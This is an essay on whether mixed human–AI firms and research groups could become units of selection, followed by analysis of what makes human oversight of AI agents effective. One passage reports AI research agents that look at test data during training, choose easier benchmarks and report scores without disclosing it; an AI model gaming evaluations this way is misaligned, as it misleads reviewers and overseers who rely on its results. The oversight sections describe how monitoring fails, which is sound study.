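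Schönfeldt applies the idea to a type of organisation in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues. Selection occurs because organisations that fail to acquire enough resources can't replicate. Once the agents are good enough, mixed organisations may be collectively more intelligent than organisations of people alone. A stronger division of labour would then give people and agents advantages inside the organisation that they wouldn't have outside it. Schönfeldt thinks political and religious organisations might evolve in a similar way.

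These preliminary results come from a theoretical analysis, with no data on actual firms. The two accounts also aren't independent, since Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures and Schönfeldt builds on Rainey's paper.

Both accounts require copied firms to be descendants, but a firm's owners would usually prefer a second branch to a new competitor. A chain of a hundred branches is arguably one large firm if the head office can change them all at once and covers their losses. It looks more like a population if the branches can fail separately and decide for themselves whether to found others. Franchises are in between. They have long used the same manual in new places with new staff, so AI would make this kind of copying cheaper and more complete rather than introduce it.

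The human half of the firm is also inherited differently from the AI half. The new accountants don't descend from the old ones. The new firm has to recruit them, much as the spores released by a lichen's fungus have to find a new partner. They resemble the old accountants only if the firm hires similar people or trains them to work similarly. That may be enough for the new firm to inherit a single trait, such as the habit of checking figures twice, if the agents teach it to every newcomer. But skills that the agents can't record or teach would be lost.

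### Sharing a model and copying routines

Millions of people use the same few language models, so the composites of people and models may not vary enough for selection to have much effect. *The sterile society* makes the related argument that AI tools in general feed what succeeded in one round into the next, so everything from news to creative work may look increasingly alike.

Composites that share a model can still differ. Two firms that rent the same model can give it different instructions, keep different records and employ different people. Rainey's inherited devices would also differ because their owners had used them differently. For selection, composites need to differ in only one trait that affects how many descendants they leave. Firms that share a model could differ, for example, in whether they require a person to check every result.

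The objection still limits what can evolve. Suppose a firm's error rate has one part due to the shared model and another due to its own procedures. The model's part is the same for the firm, its descendants and its rivals, so it can't make descendants resemble their parent more than they resemble other firms. When the developer releases a better model, errors fall at every firm, even though no firm has left more descendants. For selection among these firms, the model is therefore part of the environment, and the composite consists of the people, their agents' instructions and their records.

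Another difficulty is that traits spread between groups as well as down the generations. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares a firm's routines to genes but notes that institutional knowledge also passes between organisations. AI could increase such transfer between groups. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares an AI system that finds and incorporates useful code to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria.

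Sideways copying weakens heredity without necessarily destroying it. Suppose that every week a firm replaces a share *c* of its routines with routines from other firms chosen at random. After *t* weeks, the share of its original difference from the average firm that remains is, on average,

(1 − *c*)^*t*.

If *c* is 1%, a firm that founds another after one year still has 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of its original difference to pass on. A firm that waits ten years has 0.99⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.5%. Firms that reproduce often could therefore have useful heredity despite a lot of copying, but firms that reproduce at the usual rate probably couldn't. AI makes it cheaper both to copy a rival's routine and to found a new firm, so it isn't obvious whether AI would strengthen or weaken heredity overall.

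Copying at random isn't very realistic, though. Firms would probably prefer to copy successful ones, which would make good routines universal sooner.

### Designers and selection

One could credit selection with a feature that engineers add to an AI system, odd as that seems, because people have always selected plants and animals. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Caponi, who follows Robert Brandon in holding that artificial selection is a kind of natural selection. The bacterial communities support this view, since they varied and left descendants even though experimenters chose which of them would leave descendants.

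But this reply covers only choosing, and engineers also invent. A pigeon breeder picks from birds that already differ, while an engineer can make exactly the change she wants. Lewontin's principles don't require variation to come from any particular source, so whether selection occurs depends on what happens to the inventions afterwards. If ten firms each design a different way of checking results, and only three of them go on to found other firms, selection explains why those three methods spread, even though all ten were designed. If one developer changes the method in all ten firms at once, selection doesn't explain the change.

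Rainey accepts that the boundary between evolution and design would stay blurred in replicating AI. For now, the objection seems mostly right about widely shared models, because a developer can change them for everyone. It is less convincing for the instructions and records that each organisation keeps for itself.

### Memes instead of composites

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cognition spaces* that a person and an AI system together could become a "novel selective unit". They distinguish pairs in which the person controls a simple instrument, pairs that cooperate but remain separate, and pairs so closely integrated that perception and decisions are spread across both. In their view, people and language models now adapt to each other in a roughly Lamarckian way, and a shift to Darwinian coevolution would require AI with genuine agency that evolved autonomously. They think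 even this wouldn't guarantee a stable new individual, because something would have to align incentives and suppress conflict within it.

The mathematical model they outline is about memes, which are pieces of information such as phrases, stories and patterns of instruction that people and language models repeat. If *x*ᵢ is the share of meme *i* in the combined population of people and models, it changes at the rate

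d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ measures how readily meme *i* spreads, *f̄* is the average across all memes, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme *j* mutates into meme *i*. The first term makes a meme more common if it spreads more readily than average. The other two add memes that mutate into *i* and subtract copies of *i* that mutate into other memes.

The most important difference between people and language models is how long they remember. For each kind of agent, exposure to a meme, *E*ᵢ, follows

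d*E*ᵢ/d*t* = *α*(*Nx*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ),

where *N* is the total rate at which people and models produce material containing memes. The rate of forgetting, *α*, is higher for people, and more exposure to a meme leads to more mutations of it. For illustration, let *α* be 1 per month for people and 0.1 for language models. Six months after a phrase has almost gone out of use, people retain *e*⁻⁶ ≈ 0.2% of their exposure to it and language models retain *e*⁻⁰·⁶ ≈ 55%. Language models would then account for most of the new variants, unless people were far more prone to vary a phrase at the same exposure.

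The model treats memes as replicators in a mixed population of people and AI systems, which is ordinary cultural evolution with a new kind of participant. No variable represents a person–AI pair, so pairs can't leave descendants or die out in the model. It therefore doesn't support the suggestion that pairs are the unit of selection.

This points to a simpler alternative to composites. Perhaps routines, phrases and software spread among people and AI systems, and we don't need a new individual to explain this. Rainey can't easily dismiss this alternative, because he classes language, tools and cultural practices as inventions that changed human evolution without producing new individuals.

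Statistics about firms can't settle the question by themselves. Harré extends the Price equation to firms that contain both people and AI agents, with separate terms for selection between firms, among people and among AI agents, and for correlations between the success of one kind of member and the performance of the other. But as with the two groups of checkers, a large between-firm term wouldn't prove that firms act as units.

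A composite would explain more than memes do if its parts worked well only together and descendants inherited them together. Suppose a firm avoids mistakes because its agents keep an unusual kind of record and its staff know how to read it. If another firm can benefit from adopting the record alone, memes are enough to explain how it spreads. If the record is useless without the trained staff, and new firms get both from the same parent, we would also want to know the firms' lineage. No case of this with people and AI seems to have been documented yet, so cultural evolution is currently the better explanation.

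### Human societies as a precedent

An older dispute is whether human societies are becoming individuals even without AI. Carmel (2023) proposes in *Human societal development* that they are. Over the past 12,000 years, the largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations in a society has grown from perhaps 2–4 to several thousand. Since the first Mesopotamian city-states, it has also been nearly impossible for a small group to leave and survive entirely on its own.

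Carmel also sets out reasons for doubt. People are flexible, care about their freedom, compete and act selfishly, and their loyalties are divided because they belong to many groups at once. Division of labour in insect colonies began with reproduction, when queens separated from sterile workers, but no human society has developed anything similar. Carmel replies, following an idea of the biologist Eva Jablonka, that a cultural transition doesn't need a reproductive division of labour. Societies can become more complex through changes in how their members behave, without some people or groups having to die out while others reproduce.

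This reply keeps the word "transition" but omits what matters for selection, which is whether societies produce descendants that resemble them. Tracking the largest society in each period shows how complex societies can become, but not whether they reproduce in this way. The difficulty of leaving a society may even count against Carmel's proposal, since a group that can't survive apart from its society can't found a new one.

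Rainey doubts that societies are units of selection. He says one society may replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in parts of Britain, but societies don't have offspring in the way that beehives do. To make societies into units of selection, some authority would have to assign people to groups, ban migration and reproduction between groups, and make the successful groups split. Even then, he thinks the system would need enforcement to last, because people would have so much to gain by breaking the rules.

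A person with an inherited device avoids some of these doubts, because the pair has only two members and the child has known parents. A firm avoids fewer of them, because employees can leave for a competitor and take what they know with them. An employee can also work for three firms and use a different AI system in each, and if that person does well, it is hard to say which composite has succeeded.

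## Selection among research groups that use AI

Research groups are a better place than firms to look for selection on joint systems, because they regularly leave descendants and firms seldom do. A doctoral student learns in one laboratory how to design experiments and how much checking is enough, and may later open another laboratory and teach students the same habits. Selection in science could also act on something smaller than a group, such as an idea, a method or a researcher.

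### Ideas, researchers and groups

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave an early evolutionary account of how knowledge grows, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work, then keep the ones that pass some test. *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) describes the half-century of controversy among philosophers and psychologists that followed his 1960 paper. *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell as saying that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". The claim risks being true by definition, because if every step beyond existing knowledge counts as blind, no discovery could be a counterexample.

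A common objection to blind variation is that scientists don't guess at random. Robin, for example, read about 400 papers before it proposed thirty drugs. *Where guesses come from* (1989) grants that heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising hypotheses, direct much of the variation in science, but argues that many of them came from earlier blind variation and selection. Heintz considers Campbell's project worthwhile but criticises its reliance on blind variation.

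The reply may be right about where heuristics come from, but it includes the concession that a scientist's present guesses aren't blind. This matters little for selection among groups, which can also act on methods that people design. But selection explains less when guesses are guided. If every group could foresee which method would win, they would all adopt it and none would have to fail.

In his book *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher David Hull proposed a mechanism by which ideas become more or less common. As Hull (1988) explains in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, a summary of the book, scientists behave in ways that get other scientists to accept their views and recognize them as the source. They want credit for originality but also need support. Citing earlier work gains them support but makes them look less original. Graduate students can't offer much support at first,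 but they are likely to carry a scientist's work to later generations.

Hull uses this to explain why scientists punish false data more harshly than stolen credit, since false data hurt everyone who builds on them and stealing credit hurts only one person. Colleagues weren't very concerned when they thought the psychologist Cyril Burt had taken credit for his assistants' work, but they became alarmed when it began to look as if he had invented both the assistants and their research. Hull concludes that what is good for the individual scientist is generally good for science.

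Hull also expects science to change fastest when it is divided among competing research groups. Lloyd (2000), in *Groups on Groups*, applies this to the dispute over group selection in biology, where rival camps spent about a decade mostly calling each other names and arguing over who owned the term. But the groups Hull describes often dissolve before outsiders notice them. Such a group can leave ideas and students behind without producing another group, so competition between groups doesn't by itself make them units of selection.

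### A model of laboratories that publish, die and reproduce

Hull's optimism depends on scientists using one another's results often enough to discover the bad ones. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, doubt that they do, and cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. In their account, methods spread when students leave a laboratory and take its methods with them, and when other researchers copy the methods of successful laboratories. If careers depend on publishing, methods that yield more papers will spread, even if every researcher is honest.

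Their computer model follows 100 laboratories. Each has a power *W*, which is its probability of recognising a true hypothesis, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour. In the simplest version, a time step goes as follows:

1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so careful laboratories do fewer studies.
2. It picks a new hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true.
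3. It tests the hypothesis. A true one gives a positive result with probability *W*. A false one gives a positive result with probability *α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
4. It publishes any positive result and gains a point. Negative results go unpublished.
5. The program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest.
6. It draws ten again and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change.

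If power is 0.8, a laboratory with effort 75 has a false-positive rate of 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.8 / 16 = 5%. With effort 10, the rate is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 27%. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and each laboratory finds 80 of them. The high-effort laboratory also gets 45 positive results from the 900 false hypotheses, so 45 of its 125 positive results (36%) are wrong. The low-effort laboratory gets 240, so 240 of its 320 positive results (75%) are wrong.

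The careless laboratory also has time for more studies, which gives these averages:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 27% | 25.6 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The laboratory with effort 10 publishes more than three times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes a slightly larger number of true findings, because effort in this model has no effect on power. Readers are worse off because they can't tell which findings are true.

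When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75, effort fell to very low levels and false findings became the majority. No laboratory in the model cheats or tries to exploit the system. Effort falls because careless laboratories are copied more often.

Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication would stop the decline. They gave laboratories half a point for any replication, whatever its outcome, and took 100 points from a laboratory when another failed to replicate its finding, but effort still fell. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report that an independent rebuild of the model exposed a coding error in this test. The original program ignored changes in how often each laboratory replicated. In the corrected version, nearly all studies become replications after about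 730,000 time steps, because replications are always publishable. But laboratories gain most from careless replications, so effort falls, and laboratories then go back to new hypotheses. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction, and the error does not change their conclusion.

Even requiring half of all studies to be replications only slows the decline. Some careless laboratories always escape detection by luck, and these score highest. This is the main disagreement with Hull, who expects use by others to expose bad work. In the model, it exposes too little to change who succeeds. Hull's view is probably more accurate in fields where a result has to work before anyone can take the next step, and the model is more accurate where hiring committees count papers that few people build on.

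The historical evidence is less convincing than the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power did not improve over the five decades despite repeated appeals from statisticians. This fits selection for quick publication, but it would also fit a field in which large samples are expensive and habits change slowly. The model predicts that good methods will decline, but these methods were poor throughout the period.

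### Faster checks and better hypotheses

AI might reduce the time that rigorous work takes, for instance by rerunning an analysis overnight. In the model, careful laboratories could then start as many studies as careless ones, but the careless ones would still publish more. The table shows how many papers a laboratory with effort 10 publishes for each paper from a laboratory with effort 75.

| | Only positive results get published | All results get published |
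|---|---|---|
| Rigour takes extra time | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Rigour takes no extra time | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The careless laboratory gains most of its advantage by turning false hypotheses into positive results, and faster checking doesn't change that. If journals also published negative results, faster checking would remove the remaining advantage. The selection pressure therefore depends more on what journals accept than on how long checking takes.

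AI could also supply better hypotheses, as Robin and Co-Scientist try to do. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, examined the effect of better hypotheses in a similar model. Laboratories' effort fell to its minimum when only 1% of the available hypotheses were true, and also when 25% were true and every laboratory could draw on them without extra effort. But high effort could survive when a laboratory had to work to raise its share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25%.

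In this last case, the probability that a laboratory's hypothesis is true is

(0.01 + 0.25(*e* − 1)) / *e*.

It is 1% at an effort of 1, 13% at an effort of 2 and about 23% at an effort of 10. A careful laboratory that cuts back slightly starts to pick worse hypotheses but still tests them carefully enough to reject most of the false ones, so it publishes less. A population of careful laboratories can therefore stay careful, although a population of careless ones also stays careless.

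An AI system that gives everyone good hypotheses looks more like the free supply, which doesn't protect rigour, though it would still reduce the share of false findings at any given level of effort. Stewart and Plotkin's more hopeful result also relies on a single effort variable for both choosing and testing hypotheses. A laboratory that could choose well but test badly would escape the penalty, and agents that choose hypotheses make this combination easier.

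### What researchers gain by using AI

In these models, output determines who succeeds. Recent data on how AI affects output mostly cover people who use AI for writing or data analysis rather than groups that run research agents.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They looked for abstracts whose wording resembled text rewritten by a language model. They counted each author as an adopter from their first such paper, and compared adopters with similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

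After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in the one for biology and 60% more in the one for the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) and smaller for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). That pattern suggests much of the gain came from easier writing in English. These figures may overstate the effect of AI, because authors in a productive period post more papers that the detector could flag, so adoption and high output can coincide without one causing the other.

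Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing no longer indicates good work. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

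In the model's terms, reviewers have lost an easy but imperfect way to judge effort. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. This would help new groups from famous laboratories, whatever their methods, so a group's success would depend less on good methods and more on its ancestry.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find papers that apply AI methods among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Most of these methods are older than chatbots. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

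Some of that gap could arise because researchers who write more papers are more likely to count as AI users. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Even if every paper had the same chance of using it, a researcher with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having written at least one AI paper, compared with 7% for a researcher with 10. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap, but they say they can't fully establish causation.

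Hao and colleagues' career figures come closer to measuring reproduction. Junior scientists who used AI took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for others. Hao and colleagues treat a paper's last author as its leader, and last authorship is a reasonable sign that someone has a group. They also report that AI users were more likely ever to become leaders, but the evidence is weak, since the difference reached even *p* < 0.2 in only four of the six sciences.

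### How varied AI-assisted research is

Selection can act only on differences, and AI may be reducing them. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew equal-sized samples of papers that did and did not use AI, and measured how much of the space each sample spanned. The span was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

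Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe many researchers gathering around popular topics without interacting much, which can lead them to repeat one another's work. Of the causes they examined, data availability seemed to matter most. AI research gathers around topics with a lot of data because those topics suit AI methods.

A narrower range among AI papers doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If researchers write AI papers in addition to everything they would have written anyway, the total range can't shrink. It shrinks only if they leave other topics. That is plausible when the rewards are this large, but comparing equal-sized samples can't show whether this has happened.

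Studies of writing with language models also report different results. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted the models were 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited works that were about four months newer and slightly less well known. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only references it could confirm were real and is studying invented ones separately. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) found no loss of vocabulary in preprint abstracts after 2023, but the most common words began to change faster from year to year.

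These results are compatible, since a researcher can read more widely, use new words and still work on the same popular topic as everyone else. None of them measures how much groups differ in their methods. Two groups may study the same protein but check their results to very different standards, and selection could act on that difference however narrow their topic.

### A group that hands on its AI workflows

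Suppose a researcher leaves a group that studies bacterial enzymes to start her own, taking its prompts, its agent workflows, a model tuned on its data and several years of stored notes. One workflow blocks every analysis until a second agent has reproduced it from the raw data. Her new group works this way from its first day, much like the copied firm.

The four questions about a unit of selection have different answers for research groups in general and for this kind of inheritance.

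| Question | What researchers have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Do the groups vary? | Scientists differ in whether they use AI | Groups differ substantially in how their agents check results |
| Do they leave descendants? | Former students found laboratories | Founders take whole AI workflows with them |
| Do descendants resemble them? | Researchers learn habits from their mentors | AI makes the resemblance much closer |
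| Does the variation affect their number? | AI users publish more and lead projects sooner | Groups that check less found more groups |

Her group could pass all four tests, but the trait of interest is the blocking step, and the observations are about AI use or ordinary apprenticeship. The old group might also refuse to release the tuned model, and she might delete the step as soon as it delays a paper.

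If workflows do travel like this, copying becomes more exact. Animal breeders use a simple formula for the effect of this,

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference that their offspring keep, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose groups reproduce 50% of their analyses on average, but the groups that found new ones reproduce only 40%. If apprentices keep 30% of the difference, new groups will reproduce 47% of their analyses on average. If copied workflows preserve 90% of it, they will reproduce 41%. Exact copying would spread careful habits just as quickly if careful groups founded more laboratories, so it speeds up selection without choosing a direction.

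AI might also make new groups cheaper to start, because a founder who uses AI agents needs fewer staff. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. But junior scientists are also the people who later found laboratories. Smaller teams could mean that founders start sooner but that each group trains fewer of them, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

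Easy copying could also reduce the variation that selection acts on, since groups that all download the same popular workflow will differ little in how they check results.

In the enzyme group, people come and go while the workflow persists, so the AI part would carry more of the inheritance. Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in control. He compares people to mitochondria, which became an essential but subordinate part of the cell. Subordinating people in this way would require selection on whole groups for many generations, and a researcher who can rewrite her prompts in an afternoon is still far from subordinate to the workflow.

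The conjecture about heredity is easier to test. Researchers could compare the agent workflows of laboratories whose founders trained together with those of unrelated laboratories in the same field. If the related laboratories shared unusual checking steps that aren't in any public template, those laboratories probably inherited the steps. To show selection as well, researchers would have to follow the laboratories long enough to count how many new laboratories came from those with the steps and how many came from those without.

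## What a person needs in order to intervene

When the two agents in the enzyme group's workflow disagree about an analysis, somebody has to work out which is wrong and then change or stop the work. An intervention is an act that changes or stops what a joint system is doing, and oversight is the standing arrangement that lets people watch the system and intervene. A new laboratory can inherit this arrangement on its first day, but it still needs someone who can use it.

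### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

1. **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would change.
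3. **Self-control.** She can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it through.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of other people.

Each condition comes in degrees, and how much of each an overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. That is another reason not to blame a scientist for an error she couldn't have detected, even if she signed the paper.

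A later definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

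This definition explicitly lets several people share oversight. A doctoral student may notice that an agent is excluding the wrong cells, while only the head of the laboratory can stop the run. Neither is an effective overseer alone, and together they are effective only if the student speaks up in time and the head listens. The definition also makes results the measure of oversight. This is harder to apply in research, because it requires knowing how many errors would have got through without the overseer.

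Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for a person to be effective. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy also requires leaving enough good outputs alone that the person and the AI system do better together than either would alone. The people who judged hotel reviews with an AI did not reach synergy, because the AI did better without them. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid publishing mistakes could settle for error detection, even if its staff also throw out some good results.

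### When only one condition is missing

**Without causal power**, an overseer can only watch. Suppose a postdoc sees that a cell-counting agent has started counting dying cells as healthy. She understands the fault, is alert and wants to fix it. But her only control is a "reject" button, and the software passes rejected counts to the next step anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options. Gaube and colleagues warn that they create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so.

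A reviewer without **epistemic access** can have every power she needs and not know when to use it. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI research systems that look at test data during training and choose easier benchmarks over representative ones. Test data measure how well a system handles new cases only if the system hasn't already seen the data. A careful, honest reviewer could reject such a paper but has no reason to, because the paper reports the score without mentioning that the system had seen the test data. Carl's reviewers didn't know that an AI system had written the papers. Knowing this might not have changed their verdict, but it would have given them a reason to ask for the logs.

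**Without self-control**, a person doesn't use the knowledge and authority they have. Héloïse Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford, works with ATLAS, a survey that photographs the sky every night to find exploding stars. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it* (Stevance, 2026), she estimates that comparing one night's images with earlier ones by eye would take her a year, so software has to do most of the sorting. Suppose an astronomer is checking the software's last few hundred candidates at the end of a night shift. She can recognise and delete a camera fault, and she wants to. But nearly every candidate so far has been fine, her mind wanders, and she accepts the fault along with the rest. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about watching self-driving vehicles, which can be too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. The remedy is to redesign the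 job rather than look for an overseer with more self-control.

**Without fitting intentions**, an overseer sees the problem and lets it pass. Stevance suspects something like this happened at NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepted papers containing over 100 invented citations. The conference's board replied that wrong references in 1.1% of the papers would not necessarily invalidate their content, which Stevance calls a "who cares" attitude. The board's narrow claim is true, and the reviewers may not have had time to look up references, in which case they lacked epistemic access rather than fitting intentions.

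A conflict of roles is a clearer case. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best-looking candidates. A scientist who uses an AI agent is often in a similar position because she both checks the result and wants to publish it. If her contract is about to end and her best finding disappears when she reruns the analysis, she may fail to act even though she knows what to do.

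A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. Making overseers account for their decisions should keep them attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output through to avoid writing one. A laboratory creates the same incentive if it asks for written reasons for rejecting an agent's analysis but not for accepting one.

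### How the ability decays

An overseer who meets all four conditions at first may not meet them later. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central irony, which is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when they have to intervene, and those cases tend to be unusually hard because the system handles the easy ones.

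Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's steps, judging their safety and anticipating their consequences. The agent asks for permission repeatedly, and because nearly every request is harmless, she stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

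Each of these shortcuts is sensible on its own. When a system is almost always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and Sterz and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the result "learned carelessness". But the overseer also gets less practice at gathering evidence, doubting it and weighing alternatives, which are the skills she needs when the agent is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so if a tired user approves a mistake, later training may reinforce it.

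This argument combines two kinds of decline: fatigue, which an overseer recovers from after a break, and lost skill, which takes practice to regain. The evidence for fatigue seems stronger, partly because researchers had long studied operators who lose track of automated systems before AI agents appeared. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities after sustained use of AI, and initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. The connectivity finding is weak evidence about oversight, because a brain may do less during an easier task without having lost any ability. A more direct test would be to take the AI away after some months and see whether people find fewer planted errors than before, compared with a group that had never used it.

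Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay warning that automating routine research could weaken the training of future scientists. The warning rests on argument rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. Pertl knew enough biology to correct Co-Scientist, but a student who had learned all her biology from it might have accepted its errors. If that student later founded a laboratory, she couldn't teach her own students to catch such errors, so the loss could pass from one research group to the next.

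Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in points where the user has to stop and think, and to help her catch up with what the agent has done. They want organisations to train people to notice fatigue, rotate them through the overseer's job and preserve their expertise in the subject. Sterz and colleagues mention showing the overseer the AI's answer only after she has formed her own, so that it can't anchor her judgment. She then has to do the work the AI was supposed to save her, so a laboratory could probably do this only for a sample of cases.

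### More results than anyone can read

Even an overseer whose skills have not declined can have too much to read. In an invented example, an agent makes an error in 5% of its analyses. A reviewer who reads 10 analyses a day misses 40% of the errors in them, while one who reads 40 a day has to hurry and misses 80%. The first two rows of the table compare these reviewers, and the other rows show what happens if a reviewer reads only 10 of the 40 analyses and the laboratory uses the other 30 unread.

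| Analyses a day | Analyses read | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 40 | All 40, in a hurry | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10 at random | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 10 chosen by software that finds 80% of the errors | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Output rises fourfold and the share of errors missed doubles, so missed errors rise eightfold, from 0.2 to 1.6 a day. The hurried reviewer catches slightly more errors than the slow one and may feel more useful. But 4% of the analyses she approves are wrong, compared with 2% for the slow reviewer and 5% with no review, so a reader learns very little from her approval.

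Carefully reading 10 of the 40 results at random misses hardly more errors than rushing through all 40, and the laboratory knows which results somebody has read carefully. Choosing the 10 well is much better, which is why Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the things that help an overseer. The gain depends on the selection software not missing the same errors as the agent.

More accurate agents would help less than one might hope. For the hurried reviewer to miss only 0.2 errors a day, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If errors became that rare, she would have even less reason to pay attention and might miss more than 80% of them.

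In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, 41 from each of two exercises, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrate on borderline grades, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing enjoyable answers may keep people motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in those answers.

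Faas and colleagues used their workshops to find out what overseers need, so the workshops don't show how quickly the share of missed errors rises with workload. That relationship affects whether approved results become less reliable as workload increases. If the hurried reviewer still missed only 40% of errors, the number missed would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 a day, in step with output, and the share of wrong results among those she approved would stay the same. At Anthropic, people see only a tiny fraction of the flagged transcripts, so the quality of the preselection already matters more than how carefully anyone reads.

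### Thinking one understands

An overseer who is lost but believes she understands has no reason to ask for help. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have written about several such illusions in science. In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri cites research showing that people who use a search engine can mistake having access to knowledge for having the knowledge themselves. Students who answer test questions with an AI assistant likewise overestimate how well they understand the topic, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

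Messeri and Crockett identify two more illusions. Researchers under the illusion of exploratory breadth mistake the questions AI is well suited to answer for all the questions they could ask. Those under the illusion of objectivity believe that an AI system has no point of view, or represents every point of view. An overseer under either illusion could check each result correctly and still not notice what the project has left out.

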